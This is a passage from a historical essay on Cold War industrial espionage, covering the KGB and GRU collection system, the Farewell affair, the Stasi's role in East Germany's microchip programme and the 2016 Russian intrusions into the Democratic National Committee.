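The commission then assigned each requirement to one or more collectors. The main collectors, the KGB and the GRU, passed some of the work to allied services in Eastern Europe. At least four civilian bodies also took part, including the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the Academy of Sciences. Within the KGB, the work fell to Directorate T, set up in 1970, and to its officers abroad, known as Line X, according to *Duping the Soviets* (1996) by Gus Weiss, who was an economist on the staff of the US National Security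 Council.

Vetrov worked in the KGB's Directorate T. According to *Affaire Farewell*, an account from AASSDN, a French association of intelligence veterans, he prepared the files senior officials needed before approving collection by KGB or GRU posts abroad. So a KGB officer apparently saw at least some of the GRU's tasks.

Material that reached Moscow went through a clearing house called the Technical Center, part of the State Committee for Science and Technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) describes the center as handling the ministries' requests and reports as well as the material that collectors obtained. The ministry that had requested an item then held it, and had to report regularly on how it had used the item and how many rubles it had saved on research.

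The VPK compiled these reports every year for the head of the government and the Central Committee of the Communist Party, and sent copies to the headquarters of the collecting services. The KGB also reported directly to the Soviet leadership. *KGB report* (Chebrikov, 1986) is the KGB chairman's secret account to Mikhail Gorbachev of the previous year's work, which covered industrial espionage, counter-intelligence and the pursuit of dissidents.

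This arrangement removed much of the bargaining that usually precedes a handoff. A KGB officer who obtained a radar manual did not have to decide whether to share it with the aircraft industry, because the industry had ordered it. The services still controlled their agents and methods, but they gave up much of their power to decide who could use what they collected. In return, they got money, clear instructions and an annual score.

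### What the designers received

From 1976 to 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The KGB, the GRU and their East European allies met 60 to 70 percent of these. The Soviets judged 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements to be the most significant for military research, and the intelligence services accounted for about 90 percent of these. Academic and other open collectors helped meet about 20 percent of all satisfied requirements but only about 5 percent of the most significant ones.

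The haul included more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents. Soviet industry used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve its weapons. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and collectors could gather conference papers and NASA studies in bulk, which helps explain why such a small share was used. A designer who read ten of them to find one good idea had not necessarily wasted much time.

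The success rates are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon reported that the Soviets met about a third of the VPK's requirements each year, wholly or in part. The National Academies put the 3,500 at half of the five-year total. Weiss credited Line X with meeting two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements.

Much of the difference could come from counting over different periods. The VPK kept looking for items it had not obtained, so a request that failed in the first year might be met in the third. If collectors meet a third of the outstanding requirements every year, after three years they have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of the original list. New requests kept arriving, which would hold down the rate for the whole five years. Weiss was also writing about only one part of the KGB, and the VPK presumably assigned Line X items that it had a good chance of getting. Or he may have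 confused the success rate with a similar figure, the intelligence services' 60 to 70 percent share of all the requirements met.

One of the best results came from documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter. Engineers in the Soviet aircraft industry used them as the basis for new radars that let an aircraft find and attack others flying below it. They adopted American methods of component design, signal processing and terrain mapping, and estimated that this had saved five years and 35 million rubles. The documents also helped them write specifications for equipment to jam the F-18's radar.

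Ministries had an incentive to claim large savings, which made their managers look good. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged this but still thought the totals were conservative, because they apparently left out capital costs. The National Academies panel was more sceptical and was not convinced by a separate Pentagon study that had tried to put a value on the stolen technology.

The panel also doubted that engineers could copy a dense microchip by studying a sample, because so much depended on the factory that made it. Even American firms, with full access to the process and equipment, needed considerable time and care to reproduce a product in their own foreign plants. A few manufacturing machines, such as grinders for precision ball bearings, could help the Soviets much more. For most technologies with both civilian and military uses, the panel put the Soviet Union 5 to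 10 years behind the West and saw no sign that it was catching up.

The copying itself may have caused some of this backwardness. Soviet designers who waited for a Western model and then worked out how to build it were likely to finish after the West had moved on.

### Two services and the same targets

The KGB and the GRU had changed how they divided their work long before the VPK's lists of the 1970s. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in Britain, offered to spy for Soviet military intelligence in 1941 and gave it reports on British atomic research. By early 1944, when he met his American courier, Harry Gold, in New York, he was working for state security, which had taken the lead in spying for the Soviet atomic project.

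The GRU had recruited one of the most valuable scientific sources of the war, but another service got most of the benefit. This does not prove that the two services quarrelled over him. Moscow had a sensible reason to put one service in charge of atomic espionage, since two networks pursuing the same secret could expose each other. But the change shows how little a service could count on keeping a source it had recruited when the leadership cared enough about the intelligence.

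In May 1947 the Soviet government created the Committee of Information, a single body for foreign intelligence that took in the foreign branches of both state security and military intelligence. According to a KGB manual described in The Interpreter's *Notes on Political Espionage from USSR Territory*, one of the committee's departments organised intelligence work inside ministries and scientific institutions. In 1950 the committee reported that this work had "fully justified itself".

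By then the merger was already failing. The armed forces did not want to depend on a civilian committee for military intelligence and had taken their officers back by early 1949. In 1951 the remaining foreign intelligence work returned to the Ministry of State Security, one of the KGB's predecessors. From then on Soviet leaders kept two foreign services, and the VPK coordinated their work on military technology from above.

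By the late 1970s the GRU was doing better for several important customers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated how many requirements each service had met for five ministries:

| Industry | GRU's requirements met, compared with the KGB's |
|---|---|
| Communications equipment | 10 times as many |
| Ammunition and explosives | 5 times |
| Strategic missiles and spacecraft | 5 times |
| Nuclear weapons and lasers | 2 times |
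| Radar and large computers | 2 times |

The GRU's lead in these five industries does not show that it was the better service overall. The comparison leaves out electronics, aviation and armour, the industries whose research gained the most, and it counts requirements without weighing their value. The GRU's ten-to-one lead in communications is still impressive, because communications was one of the two industries for which the collectors met the most requirements.

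The American analysts thought the GRU was more scientifically oriented than the KGB, took more risks and understood its customers better. Most of its officers had technical training and years of service in a military speciality. About 1,500 of them worked abroad, and all had to collect scientific material. The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, but fewer than 300 were abroad. GRU officers could pose as staff of the Soviet airline or merchant fleet, which also gave them ways to carry equipment home. The KGB made more use of academic exchanges.

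Officers of both services also worked under cover in the foreign trade organisations. Each officer sent what he collected home through his own service so that the VPK would credit that service. Two colleagues in the same trade office could therefore be competing for the same item for different services.

In the Pentagon's list of 33 selected acquisitions, the GRU alone collected 11, the KGB alone collected nine, both services collected seven, and other bodies collected six. The overlap was greatest for the most sensitive military subjects. The list names both services as collectors for all three entries on strategic missiles and for the documents on the radars of the F-14, F-15 and F-18. Both also obtained papers on Kevlar fibre, which Soviet industry used in missiles.

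Some of this duplication was deliberate. CIA analysts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Moscow wanted several channels so that no defence ministry would depend on just one. The analysts were referring to the East European services, but their explanation makes sense for the KGB and the GRU as well. If an American company dismissed the KGB's informant, the GRU might still have someone at a subsidiary in Europe.

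Having both the KGB and the GRU target the same company increased the risk of exposure. Even if they used separate agents, either service could alert the company, and tighter security would then hurt both. The annual scores added to the risk, since an officer who waited for a safer moment might see the other service get the credit.

### What the engineers knew about the source

There is little direct evidence of how the Soviet services disguised stolen papers before engineers saw them. The requests suggest that the services did not try to hide which country or company an item came from. In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry asked for technical documents on three named models of the IBM 370 computer. An engineer who had ordered IBM manuals would have known that they did not come from a Soviet institute.

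The names of some copies also revealed their origin. Soviet engineers based a microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and called it the KR580IK80A, keeping the American part number to avoid confusion. Hiding its origin would have made the chip harder to use, because designers could not have matched it to Western documents.

The services needed to hide the person or route that had supplied the item. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, gave secrets to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. The Soviets estimated that the material had advanced their radar technology by about five years. A designer in Moscow could study the material without knowing about Bell, the Polish officers who met him or how the papers had travelled. Passing the material from one service to another gave Bell some of the protection that a rewritten report would otherwise have provided.

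According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, KGB experts also often withheld their names when they questioned scientists returning from trips to the West. Secrecy was stricter in the wartime atomic project, whose scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, used stolen reports without telling most colleagues where his ideas came from.

When the Soviets bought equipment illegally, they mainly had to hide its destination from the seller. The Insider has described how the KGB set up a network of front companies in the 1970s to buy Western military technology. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, reportedly had more than 75 firms at one point. In 1983 his companies moved American VAX computers through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. Customs officers seized some of the equipment, but the rest got through. The Soviet factory at the end of this route knew that the machines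 were American, so nobody had to hide their origin from it.

### Vetrov and the altered goods

Vetrov was an engineer who had served with the KGB in Paris in the late 1960s. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes how Vetrov crashed a car while drunk in 1970 and asked a French friend, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide the crash. Prévost worked for the electronics company Thomson-CSF and had links with the DST, the French counter-intelligence service. Ten years later, back in Moscow and disillusioned, Vetrov contacted Prévost again and offered to spy.

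He chose the DST because he believed that the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. He handed over secrets in a Moscow market by swapping shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché. He did not ask for money. The French code-named him Farewell.

Vetrov evaluated what Line X collected, so he could see what the designers wanted, what they had received and which officers had supplied it. He passed on about 4,000 documents and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. Compartments in the field could not protect the KGB from this, because spying for industry required somebody to match requests with results, and a person in that position would be an exceptionally valuable source for a rival service.

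President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source in July 1981, and the papers went to the CIA. In January 1982 Weiss met William Casey, the agency's director, with a plan to exploit them. Western governments now knew which technology the KGB wanted. They could expel the Line X officers at once, but they could also let the Soviets obtain versions of that technology that looked genuine and would later fail.

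Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. This is an unusual answer to the use-or-hide decision, because discovery would have extended the damage to material the Americans had never tampered with.

Casey and Reagan approved the plan, and the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. According to Oleson, Casey kept it from the White House chief of staff, James Baker, from Congress and from nearly everyone at the State Department. The task force also bypassed sceptical senior officials in the CIA. The secrecy protected Vetrov and the altered goods, and kept out people who might have stopped the operation because they favoured better relations with Moscow.

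By Weiss's account, the Soviets put altered computer chips into military equipment and installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Pentagon supplied misleading information on stealth aircraft and space defence. Oleson adds pipeline-control software to this list. He also repeats an account of a Texas Instruments chip-testing machine that the Soviets obtained in Rotterdam after the Americans had altered it to work normally for the first few months.

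In early 1982 Vetrov stabbed two people in a Moscow park, killing a fellow KGB officer. The investigation uncovered his spying, and the Soviets executed him. His death removed one reason for secrecy, because disclosing what he had supplied could no longer endanger him, and in 1985 the Pentagon published details of the VPK system. That year the secrecy also led Mitterrand to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share the papers, and he dismissed the head of the French service.

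### Disputed effects

The most famous claim about the altered goods comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had worked for Reagan's National Security Council. Reed wrote that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A former KGB chief in the region denied this and blamed a much smaller accident on poor construction. Weiss proposed the scheme and had good reason to publicize its successes, but his article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline and no explosion. The account of the turbines is plausible, but the evidence so far is not enough to establish that the explosion happened.

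Weiss's claim that the Soviet space shuttle was "a rejected NASA design" is also doubtful. Moscow approved its shuttle programme in 1976, years before Vetrov approached the French, and the orbiter flew successfully without a crew in 1988. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had a simpler explanation for the shuttle's resemblance to the American one. It said Soviet engineers had read a great many unclassified NASA documents. The Americans may have planted some misleading shuttle papers in the 1980s, but they did not choose the vehicle's basic design.

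The expulsions are easier to confirm than the sabotage. Casey sent his deputy to warn the NATO governments, and about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or compromised. Weiss concluded that Soviet technology collection never recovered. A later National Academies panel reviewed classified and published evidence and could not identify any overall change in the Soviet bloc's efforts in the late 1980s (*Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, 1991).

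The Soviets also had at least one major success soon after the operation began. In late 1983 and early 1984 they illegally acquired precision milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine Company and controls for them from Norway's Kongsberg. These machines let them make much quieter propellers for submarines and surface ships. The loss of Line X officers in Europe must have hurt, but the GRU and the trade organisations still had ways to get equipment.

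Weiss also claimed that the Soviets never detected the altered goods. He was well placed to know what the Americans had sent, but not whether a Soviet factory had found a bad chip in testing and quietly thrown it away or returned it to a storeroom. The published accounts of sabotage come almost entirely from the side that carried it out, and they would not have included such cases.

### Customers who could not complain

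Ordinary trade gives a buyer several ways to find a defect. Philip Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union’s acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that Soviet enterprises liked Western suppliers partly because these firms had to honour contracts and provide spare parts and maintenance. A factory that received a stolen machine got none of this. If the machine failed, its engineers could not ask the manufacturer whether other customers had had the same problem.

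They could ask the KGB, but the KGB had its own reputation to protect. Citing the historian Derek Leebaert, Oleson writes that managers took the blame when factories broke down, while the KGB insisted that the technology was the best in the West. If this is accurate, the KGB defended the technology when it could have investigated the supplier. A manager who kept complaining would have challenged both the quality of a secret operation and the success figures the KGB reported to the leadership.

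Soviet ideas about intelligence may have added to the problem. The CIA's *Theory of Soviet Intelligence* contrasts Western analysts, who make more use of open sources, with Soviet officers, who believed that important secrets should come directly from classified files and informants. The Americans were supplying the kind of evidence the KGB valued most, since an officer with that belief would be inclined to trust a stolen blueprint over a published article that contradicted it.

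Soviet engineers had some protection because they knew the equipment was American, could test it themselves and could compare papers that the KGB and the GRU had obtained separately. The altered chips were designed to pass acceptance tests, so even a buyer who knew their full supply route might have accepted them. Secrecy would have mattered more after the first failures, when someone who had bought the chips openly could have questioned the supplier and compared experiences with other users.

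The system therefore probably made Soviet users easier to deceive, mainly by making their mistakes last longer. The missing evidence is a Soviet record that follows an altered item from delivery to failure and shows who complained, who answered and how long the factory kept using it. Such a record would make it possible to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of a well-made fake.

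## The Stasi and East Germany's microchip programme

From the late 1970s, East Germany tried to build its own microchip industry. Western export controls kept it from buying most of the machines it needed, and the Soviet Union shared little of its technology, for military reasons. The East German leadership gave much of the work to Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned group known for its microscopes and lenses, and relied on the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, to help obtain what the engineers could not buy openly.

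The Stasi was both a foreign intelligence service and a secret police force. Its foreign branch, the HV A, stole Western technology, while other departments watched East German factories for spies and disloyal staff. They all worked for the same minister, whereas in the Soviet Union a commission had to pass the ministries' requirement lists to the KGB and the GRU.

The HV A destroyed most of its files after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. But a database listing what its agents had delivered survived by luck, as did many of the domestic departments' papers. Historians can use these records to trace stolen material much of the way to the factory.

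### From the agent to the evaluation department

Hans Rehder was a physicist at the West German company Telefunken, with a wife, four children and heavy debts. In 1957 he began selling company secrets to men he took for officials of East Germany's machine-building ministry. His handlers apparently did not tell him until January 1959 that they were from the Stasi, and he carried on. According to *Seduced by Secrets*, Macrakis's history of the Stasi's technical espionage, he had delivered documents worth an estimated 4 to 5 million West German marks by 1961. He spied for 28 years without being caught. His file survived because the Stasi's counter-intelligence side, which ran him, kept its records.

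The HV A's own agents delivered material through a more formal system. One agent, Peter Köhler, worked for Texas Instruments and had the cover name "Schulze", according to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper by the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017). Suppose that in the summer of 1989 Köhler photographed the process notes for a memory chip and gave the film to his case officer. The officer's unit would then have to fill in a cover sheet.

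The archive page Stasi-Mediathek's *Dienstanweisung Nr. HV A 1/88* reproduces the order that set out this procedure. It was the last such order in force, and the copy bears the date 2 May 1989, six months before the Wall fell. The cover sheet recorded:

- the date of receipt, the unit and the case officer
- the source's registration number, cover name and reliability
- the type of item, such as an informant's report, a document or a sample
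- the number of items and the medium
- a short title and a distribution list

These entries do not include the source's real name. The sheet and the notes went to Abteilung V, the department that evaluated scientific and technical material for the HV A. Its staff could compare the notes with everything else that had arrived under the same number and judge whether "Schulze" was reliable, without knowing that he was Köhler. The case officer knew his identity, but the engineers who eventually received the notes did not need to know either his identity or his record.

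If an informant's deliveries looked suspicious, the evaluators could propose a formal assessment, in which they would review the value and reliability of the informant's material over a longer period. This was a sensible precaution because the CIA had recently been feeding altered technology to the Soviet bloc. But it could catch a good fake only if the factory's complaints reached Abteilung V.

The department was also involved before the theft. Under the order, officers who saw a chance to get a document or sample had to offer it to Abteilung V, which could write an opinion or a more exact list of what to look for. A district office that wanted extra money had to explain how it would get the material, how this would affect the security of the case and why the price was justified. If the seller wanted payment in advance, the office also had to justify the risk. Stasi-Mediathek lists separate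 rules for military samples, which fell under a 1984 order from the minister.

### What the engineers learned

The cover sheet held most of the information that could lead back to Köhler, so the simplest way to sanitise the material was to hold back the sheet and pass on only the notes. The order's rules on technical offers and samples specify who should assess and register them, but do not include a cover story for the factory or require officers to rewrite anything. There is little other evidence of how much the Stasi changed the documents themselves.

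As in the Soviet case, the Stasi probably hid who supplied the papers or how they arrived, and did not try to hide that they were Western. The HV A also obtained some unembargoed Western products just so that industry could compare or copy them. Abteilung V registered these separately and did not grade them.

East German officials sometimes disguised where a chip came from to mislead people at home. In July 1985 Gerhardt Ronneberger, who ran the state electronics trading company, was negotiating to buy about 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer. The manufacturer agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. The chips cost about half as much as domestic ones, but a colleague of Ronneberger's told the sellers that the main purpose was to have something to show the Politburo. Ronneberger reported him to the Stasi for this.

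A leader who saw those chips might have concluded that the domestic industry was doing well and deserved more money. The disguise did not protect any source, and it would have kept the government from learning whether its programme worked.

### The Stasi office inside Carl Zeiss Jena

The Stasi opened an office for Zeiss on 1 March 1968 with 38 posts, ten of which came from a smaller group that already watched the firm. Buthmann (1997), in *Kadersicherung im Kombinat VEB Carl Zeiss Jena*, a study based on Stasi and party archives, considers it the best staffed of the Stasi's factory offices. By 1986 the office was watching a Zeiss group with 24 plants and about 69,000 employees.

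The office answered to the Stasi's district headquarters in Gera. It took technical guidance from a section in Berlin that was responsible for the electronics industry and belonged to Main Department XVIII, the economic counter-intelligence department. Buthmann's chart of the office's connections in 1988 and 1989 also includes the HV A's electronics department and a "central evaluation group" at Zeiss. The group's name suggests that it examined incoming material, and the HV A's papers may well have entered the firm there.

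An office of this kind makes a handoff easier. A foreign intelligence service usually has to rely on a factory to identify which engineers need a document and which of them can keep it secret. The officers in Jena vetted the staff themselves and had informants in senior posts, so they could show Köhler's notes to a few chosen people and watch how they used them. The British had done something similar with Ultra when they put liaison units in a general's headquarters but outside the general's command.

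Engineers could also send questions back through the office. If the notes left out the temperature of one furnace, an engineer in Jena could tell the Stasi officer, who could tell the HV A, which could ask Köhler at the next meeting. The engineer and Köhler would still know nothing about each other. In a factory without such an office, an engineer might never find out whom to ask. The surviving papers do not establish how often questions were sent back this way.

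It helped less once the work spread beyond a few people. The Zeiss group's chip designers were in Dresden, and the programme also depended on factories in Erfurt and Frankfurt (Oder), several universities and the Academy of Sciences. Each had its own Stasi office or department. Engineers who needed to compare results across these sites faced several sets of guards, who would all be in trouble if something leaked.

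Military work made the rules even stricter. In 1983 the Politburo gave Zeiss 42 military projects, the largest being an optical seeker to guide naval missiles. A Stasi report of July 1986 described the civilian high-technology programme as a cover for this research. The two shared much of their science, so chip engineers came under rules designed for weapons. The Politburo cancelled the missile seeker in January 1987, but by then the project had already shaped how Zeiss handled secrets.

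Buthmann's study also describes how officers tried to influence how the work was organised. They wanted to be able to trace any faulty product to the person responsible. That may help to catch a saboteur, but chip-making produces many failed batches, and engineers who expect the secret police to ask about each one have good reason not to report them.

The officers knew that the firm was in trouble. In September 1987 a manager told them that anyone who questioned the general director, Wolfgang Biermann, was treated so harshly that people preferred to say nothing. Ronneberger, who was also a Stasi informant, had complained about Biermann's methods as early as March 1976. But Biermann sat on the party's Central Committee, and there is no record of the Stasi recommending his dismissal, although it was much tougher on his subordinates.

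Buthmann concludes that the Stasi was above all a hindrance to the economy. He had worked in an East German optoelectronics institute, and his material is strong on how the Stasi selected and intimidated staff. It is harder to say how much of the damage came from secrecy, since the engineers also had to cope with Biermann, central planning and shortages of nearly everything.

### The one-megabit chip

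On 12 September 1988 Biermann presented Erich Honecker, the East German leader, with a working sample of a one-megabit memory chip. One of the Stasi's deputy ministers warmly congratulated Biermann. Toshiba had been mass-producing chips of this capacity since 1986.

An internal party paper of September 1989, which Buthmann reproduces, was more candid than the newspapers. It compared East Germany's progress with the dates of mass production abroad:

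| Memory chip | East German sample | Small-scale production | Mass production | Mass production abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | 1981 | 1986 | 1988 | 1979–80 |
| 256 kilobits | 1987 | 1988 | 1990 (planned) | 1983 |
| 1 megabit | 1988 | 1989 | 1992 (planned) | 1986–87 |
| 4 megabits | 1991 (planned) | 1993 (planned) | 1994–95 (planned) | 1989–90 |

The delay in mass production shrank only in forecasts, from eight or nine years for the 64-kilobit chip to about five for the 4-megabit one. East Germany never managed to mass-produce even the 256-kilobit chip economically.

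The 64-kilobit chip took seven years to go from sample to mass production, which fits the National Academies panel's point that much depends on the factory. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 500 East German marks to make, but the state sold it to its own factories for 17 marks.

The Toshiba affair shows how much a willing supplier mattered. In 1985 Ronneberger persuaded Toshiba to break the embargo and sell equipment and know-how for 256-kilobit chips for 25 million West German marks. Its staff were helpful and answered questions. Two years later, when the company was in serious trouble over milling machines it had sold to the Soviet Union, it offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the chip deal, including the designs.

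Ronneberger agreed. While Toshiba's representatives watched, he broke copies of the templates, made for the occasion, and put them in an acid bath. The originals stayed in East Germany. Toshiba had no way of checking whether any templates remained. But the East Germans lost access to Toshiba's engineers, who were the easiest source for what they could not work out from the templates.

Siemens acquired the technology legally, under a licence from Toshiba, and was mass-producing one-megabit chips in 1988, the year Zeiss had a sample. Siemens also had better suppliers and could buy whatever machines it liked, so secrecy can't explain the whole difference.

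Some people in the Stasi understood that making sample chips was different from producing them on an industrial scale. In August 1989 the State Planning Commission reported that the one-megabit chip had gone into production. The copy in the Stasi's files has a red question mark beside this claim. Buthmann thinks an officer in the economic department probably added the mark.

### Who did the collecting

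Stasi departments other than the HV A also spied in the West. In 1989 at least 3,000 West Germans were working for the Stasi. The HV A ran about 1,550 informants in West Germany, so roughly half belonged to other departments. Stasi-Mediathek describes the counter-intelligence departments as almost the HV A's equals in collecting scientific, political and military information. Rehder was one of their agents, although his papers on radio technology were exactly what the HV A's scientific officers were looking for.

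Even more bodies collected military intelligence. The HV A had a department for it. The Stasi's Main Department I, which guarded East Germany's armed forces, also spied on West Germany's. The Defence Ministry had its own intelligence service. In May 1985 the HV A produced a report on American arms policy, and in July military intelligence produced one on American and West German weapons in space. This is good evidence that their work overlapped, but not that they quarrelled over it.

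Trade officials handled most of the smuggling. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, a Stasi officer, ran a secretive trading organisation called KoKo. Ronneberger ran the trading division that bought embargoed electronics and reported to the economic counter-intelligence department under the cover name "Saale". Karl Nendel, a state secretary in the electronics ministry, also helped that department. The HV A could therefore bring in a stolen document while the equipment needed to use it arrived through a different part of the Stasi.

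The leaders of these organisations did keep one another informed. In April 1977 the Stasi wrote a paper on importing complete semiconductor factories, and Buthmann found three names on its distribution list: Schalck-Golodkowski; Markus Wolf, who headed the HV A; and Rudi Mittig, a deputy to the minister of state security.

It made sense to use several channels, because HV A agents were well placed to copy papers, while traders could move a two-tonne machine across a border. But Ronneberger's superiors depended on him for goods and were also supposed to judge whether he was a traitor. West Germany had imprisoned him for several months in 1982, and the Stasi never fully settled whether he had changed sides. When secrets seemed to be leaking from his office in 1988, the Stasi asked Ronneberger himself to explain the leaks.

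Suspicion could be as damaging as a leak. After the West Germans arrested an important supplier, Ronneberger found a replacement who delivered difficult items quickly. Ronneberger's case officer, Artur Wenzel, thought this was too good to be true and decided the new man must be working for Western intelligence. The Stasi set traps for the man for a year and found nothing, but Wenzel still forbade Ronneberger to deal with him. The CIA's sabotage gave Wenzel some reason to worry, but no evidence could have cleared the man, and the industry lost a supplier.

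### What the stolen technology was worth

Macrakis argues that the Stasi was good at collecting intelligence but much less good at getting the results into the economy. She blames this partly on the weak economy and partly on a closed spy culture, whose members became absorbed in running agents and protecting their own power. Her book's wider argument, as Glitz and Meyersson summarise it, is that the secrecy of high-tech espionage clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East German research suffered as more money went into stealing.

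An engineer with a problem would normally read about it, phone someone at another laboratory or take it to a conference. In the chip programme, if the problem came from a stolen document, each of those steps could expose the theft. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports Macrakis's view that espionage had worked better earlier. It helped East Germany copy the IBM 360, a 1960s mainframe on which the state computer maker Robotron modelled its own machines, but it stalled at the one-megabit chip.

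Glitz and Meyersson tried to measure the benefits across the whole economy. They used the HV A's surviving database, which lists 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, along with dates, cover names and keywords. The keywords let them assign each item to one or more industries, such as chemicals or electronics.

They compared these flows with *total factor productivity*, or TFP, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If an East German plant has as many workers and machines as a West German one but makes half as much, its TFP is half as high. For each industry, the gap at any time is

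*G* = ln(TFP in the West ÷ TFP in the East).

The logarithm means that a given change in *G* always stands for the same percentage change in relative productivity. The economists then estimated, in simplified form,

change in *G* = *β* × (earlier inflow of stolen information) + other factors.

If *β* is negative, the gap narrowed more, or widened less, in industries about which the agents had sent more material. The other factors include research activity on both sides and how far behind the East German industry was at the start.

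The Stasi may have spied most heavily in industries the party already favoured. Those industries would have had better managers and first call on scarce materials, so they might have improved without the stolen papers. TFP adjusts for labour and capital, which removes only part of this problem.

Glitz and Meyersson tried two ways around this problem. First, they used only material from informants who were already active at the start of the period. A chemist recruited in 1965, for example, would keep sending papers on chemicals in 1980, whatever the party's latest priorities were. Second, they looked at informants who suddenly stopped delivering, which cut the flow of information to an industry for reasons that might have nothing to do with its prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. They also tested whether East German spying explained the productivity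 gap between West Germany and other rich countries, and found no relationship, as expected.

The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If an East German industry was 40 percent as productive as its Western counterpart, it would have been about 35 percent as productive without the stolen information. That is a large gain from a few thousand agents, but the industry would still have been much less productive than its Western counterpart.

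The size of the estimate seems to depend a good deal on the method of calculation. The 2017 version implied a fall of only a few percent on the same scale, though the direction was the same. The database covers what the HV A collected, so it probably misses much of what the counter-intelligence departments and Ronneberger's traders brought in. If smuggled machines went to the same industries as stolen papers, some of the effect attributed to the papers may have come from the machines. The economists allowed for several other measures of technology transfer and found little difference, but smuggling is hard to measure.

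Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items, so Abteilung V's work in finding them among nearly 190,000 looks more important than the number of agents. The gains were also larger in industries close to the West German level. Chemical engineers who already understand nearly all of a process can use a missing formula straight away, but a chip factory that lacks clean air, pure materials and measuring equipment may still be unable to make a chip even with the whole design.

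The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they look. Macrakis's most telling example is a technology in which East Germany was years behind, while the economists' figure is an average that includes industries where it was nearly level. Both accounts also agree that espionage displaced research. The economists found that industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. In remarks carried by OODA Loop, Meyersson told a reporter that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

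Researchers still disagree about whether the programme was a success. Glitz and Meyersson thought it was, if everything the agents sent is counted. But their equation holds research activity constant, so it may leave out the harm done when stolen papers replaced research. A rise in productivity also doesn't show whether the money was well spent. By the party's own figures, microelectronics cost 14 billion marks, and a manager at Zeiss complained to the Stasi in 1988 that they could not even sell the results in the West.

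The study does not measure the effect of secrecy either. All 189,725 items passed through the HV A's system, so the study cannot compare them with similar items that engineers could discuss freely. Even if the stolen papers raised productivity by the full 13.3 percent, they might have raised it much more if engineers had been allowed to talk about them.

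## Two Russian services inside the Democratic Party's network

The KGB, the GRU and the Stasi's departments often collected the same Western technology, but surviving records rarely show two of them working on the same target at the same time. In May 2016, American investigators found two Russian intelligence groups in the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party. Security researchers call them APT29, or Cozy Bear, and APT28, or Fancy Bear. Western governments later attributed APT29 to the SVR, the foreign intelligence service that Russia formed from part of the KGB. APT28 belongs to the GRU.

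Both groups could reach the same files. The GRU published what it stole, while investigators have not publicly traced any of the published DNC documents to the SVR.

### One network, two break-ins

CrowdStrike (2020), the security company the DNC hired, has republished its June 2016 report with a later timeline. The fullest account of the GRU's part is the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment of twelve GRU officers. No court has tested its charges. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* adds what American officials knew at the time.

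| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | APT29 enters the DNC's network | CrowdStrike |
| September 2015 | The FBI first warns the DNC's computer contractor | CrowdStrike |
| 18 April 2016 | The GRU enters the DNC's network | Grand Jury for the District of Columbia |
| 19 April | GRU officers register the address dcleaks.com | Grand Jury for the District of Columbia |
| 28 April | The contractor notices an intruder | CrowdStrike |
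| 25 May to 1 June | The GRU steals thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server | Grand Jury for the District of Columbia |
| 8 June | The DCLeaks website opens | Grand Jury for the District of Columbia |
| 10–13 June | CrowdStrike removes the intruders | CrowdStrike |
| 14 June | The DNC makes the break-in public | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
| 15 June | "Guccifer 2.0" posts the first DNC documents | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
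| 22 July | WikiLeaks posts about 20,000 DNC emails | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |

APT29 kept quiet about what it took, but its break-in was not especially discreet. According to IBTimes UK's *Russian hacking report released by FBI and DHS*, the group emailed a malicious link to more than 1,000 people, and at least one of them activated the malware.

The GRU entered the DNC's network through that of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's body for elections to the House of Representatives. In early April it sent a deceptive email to a DCCC employee, who typed in her password. The GRU used the password to enter the DCCC's network, where its malware recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. On 18 April it captured the login of a DCCC employee who also had access to the DNC's network. By June the GRU had reached about 33 DNC computers. It compressed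 documents in bulk and sent them through an encrypted channel to a computer it rented in Illinois.

CrowdStrike found that the two groups had broken into the same systems and separately stolen identical credentials. Groups working together would have had little need to steal the same credentials twice, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that they were cooperating or that either knew the other was there.

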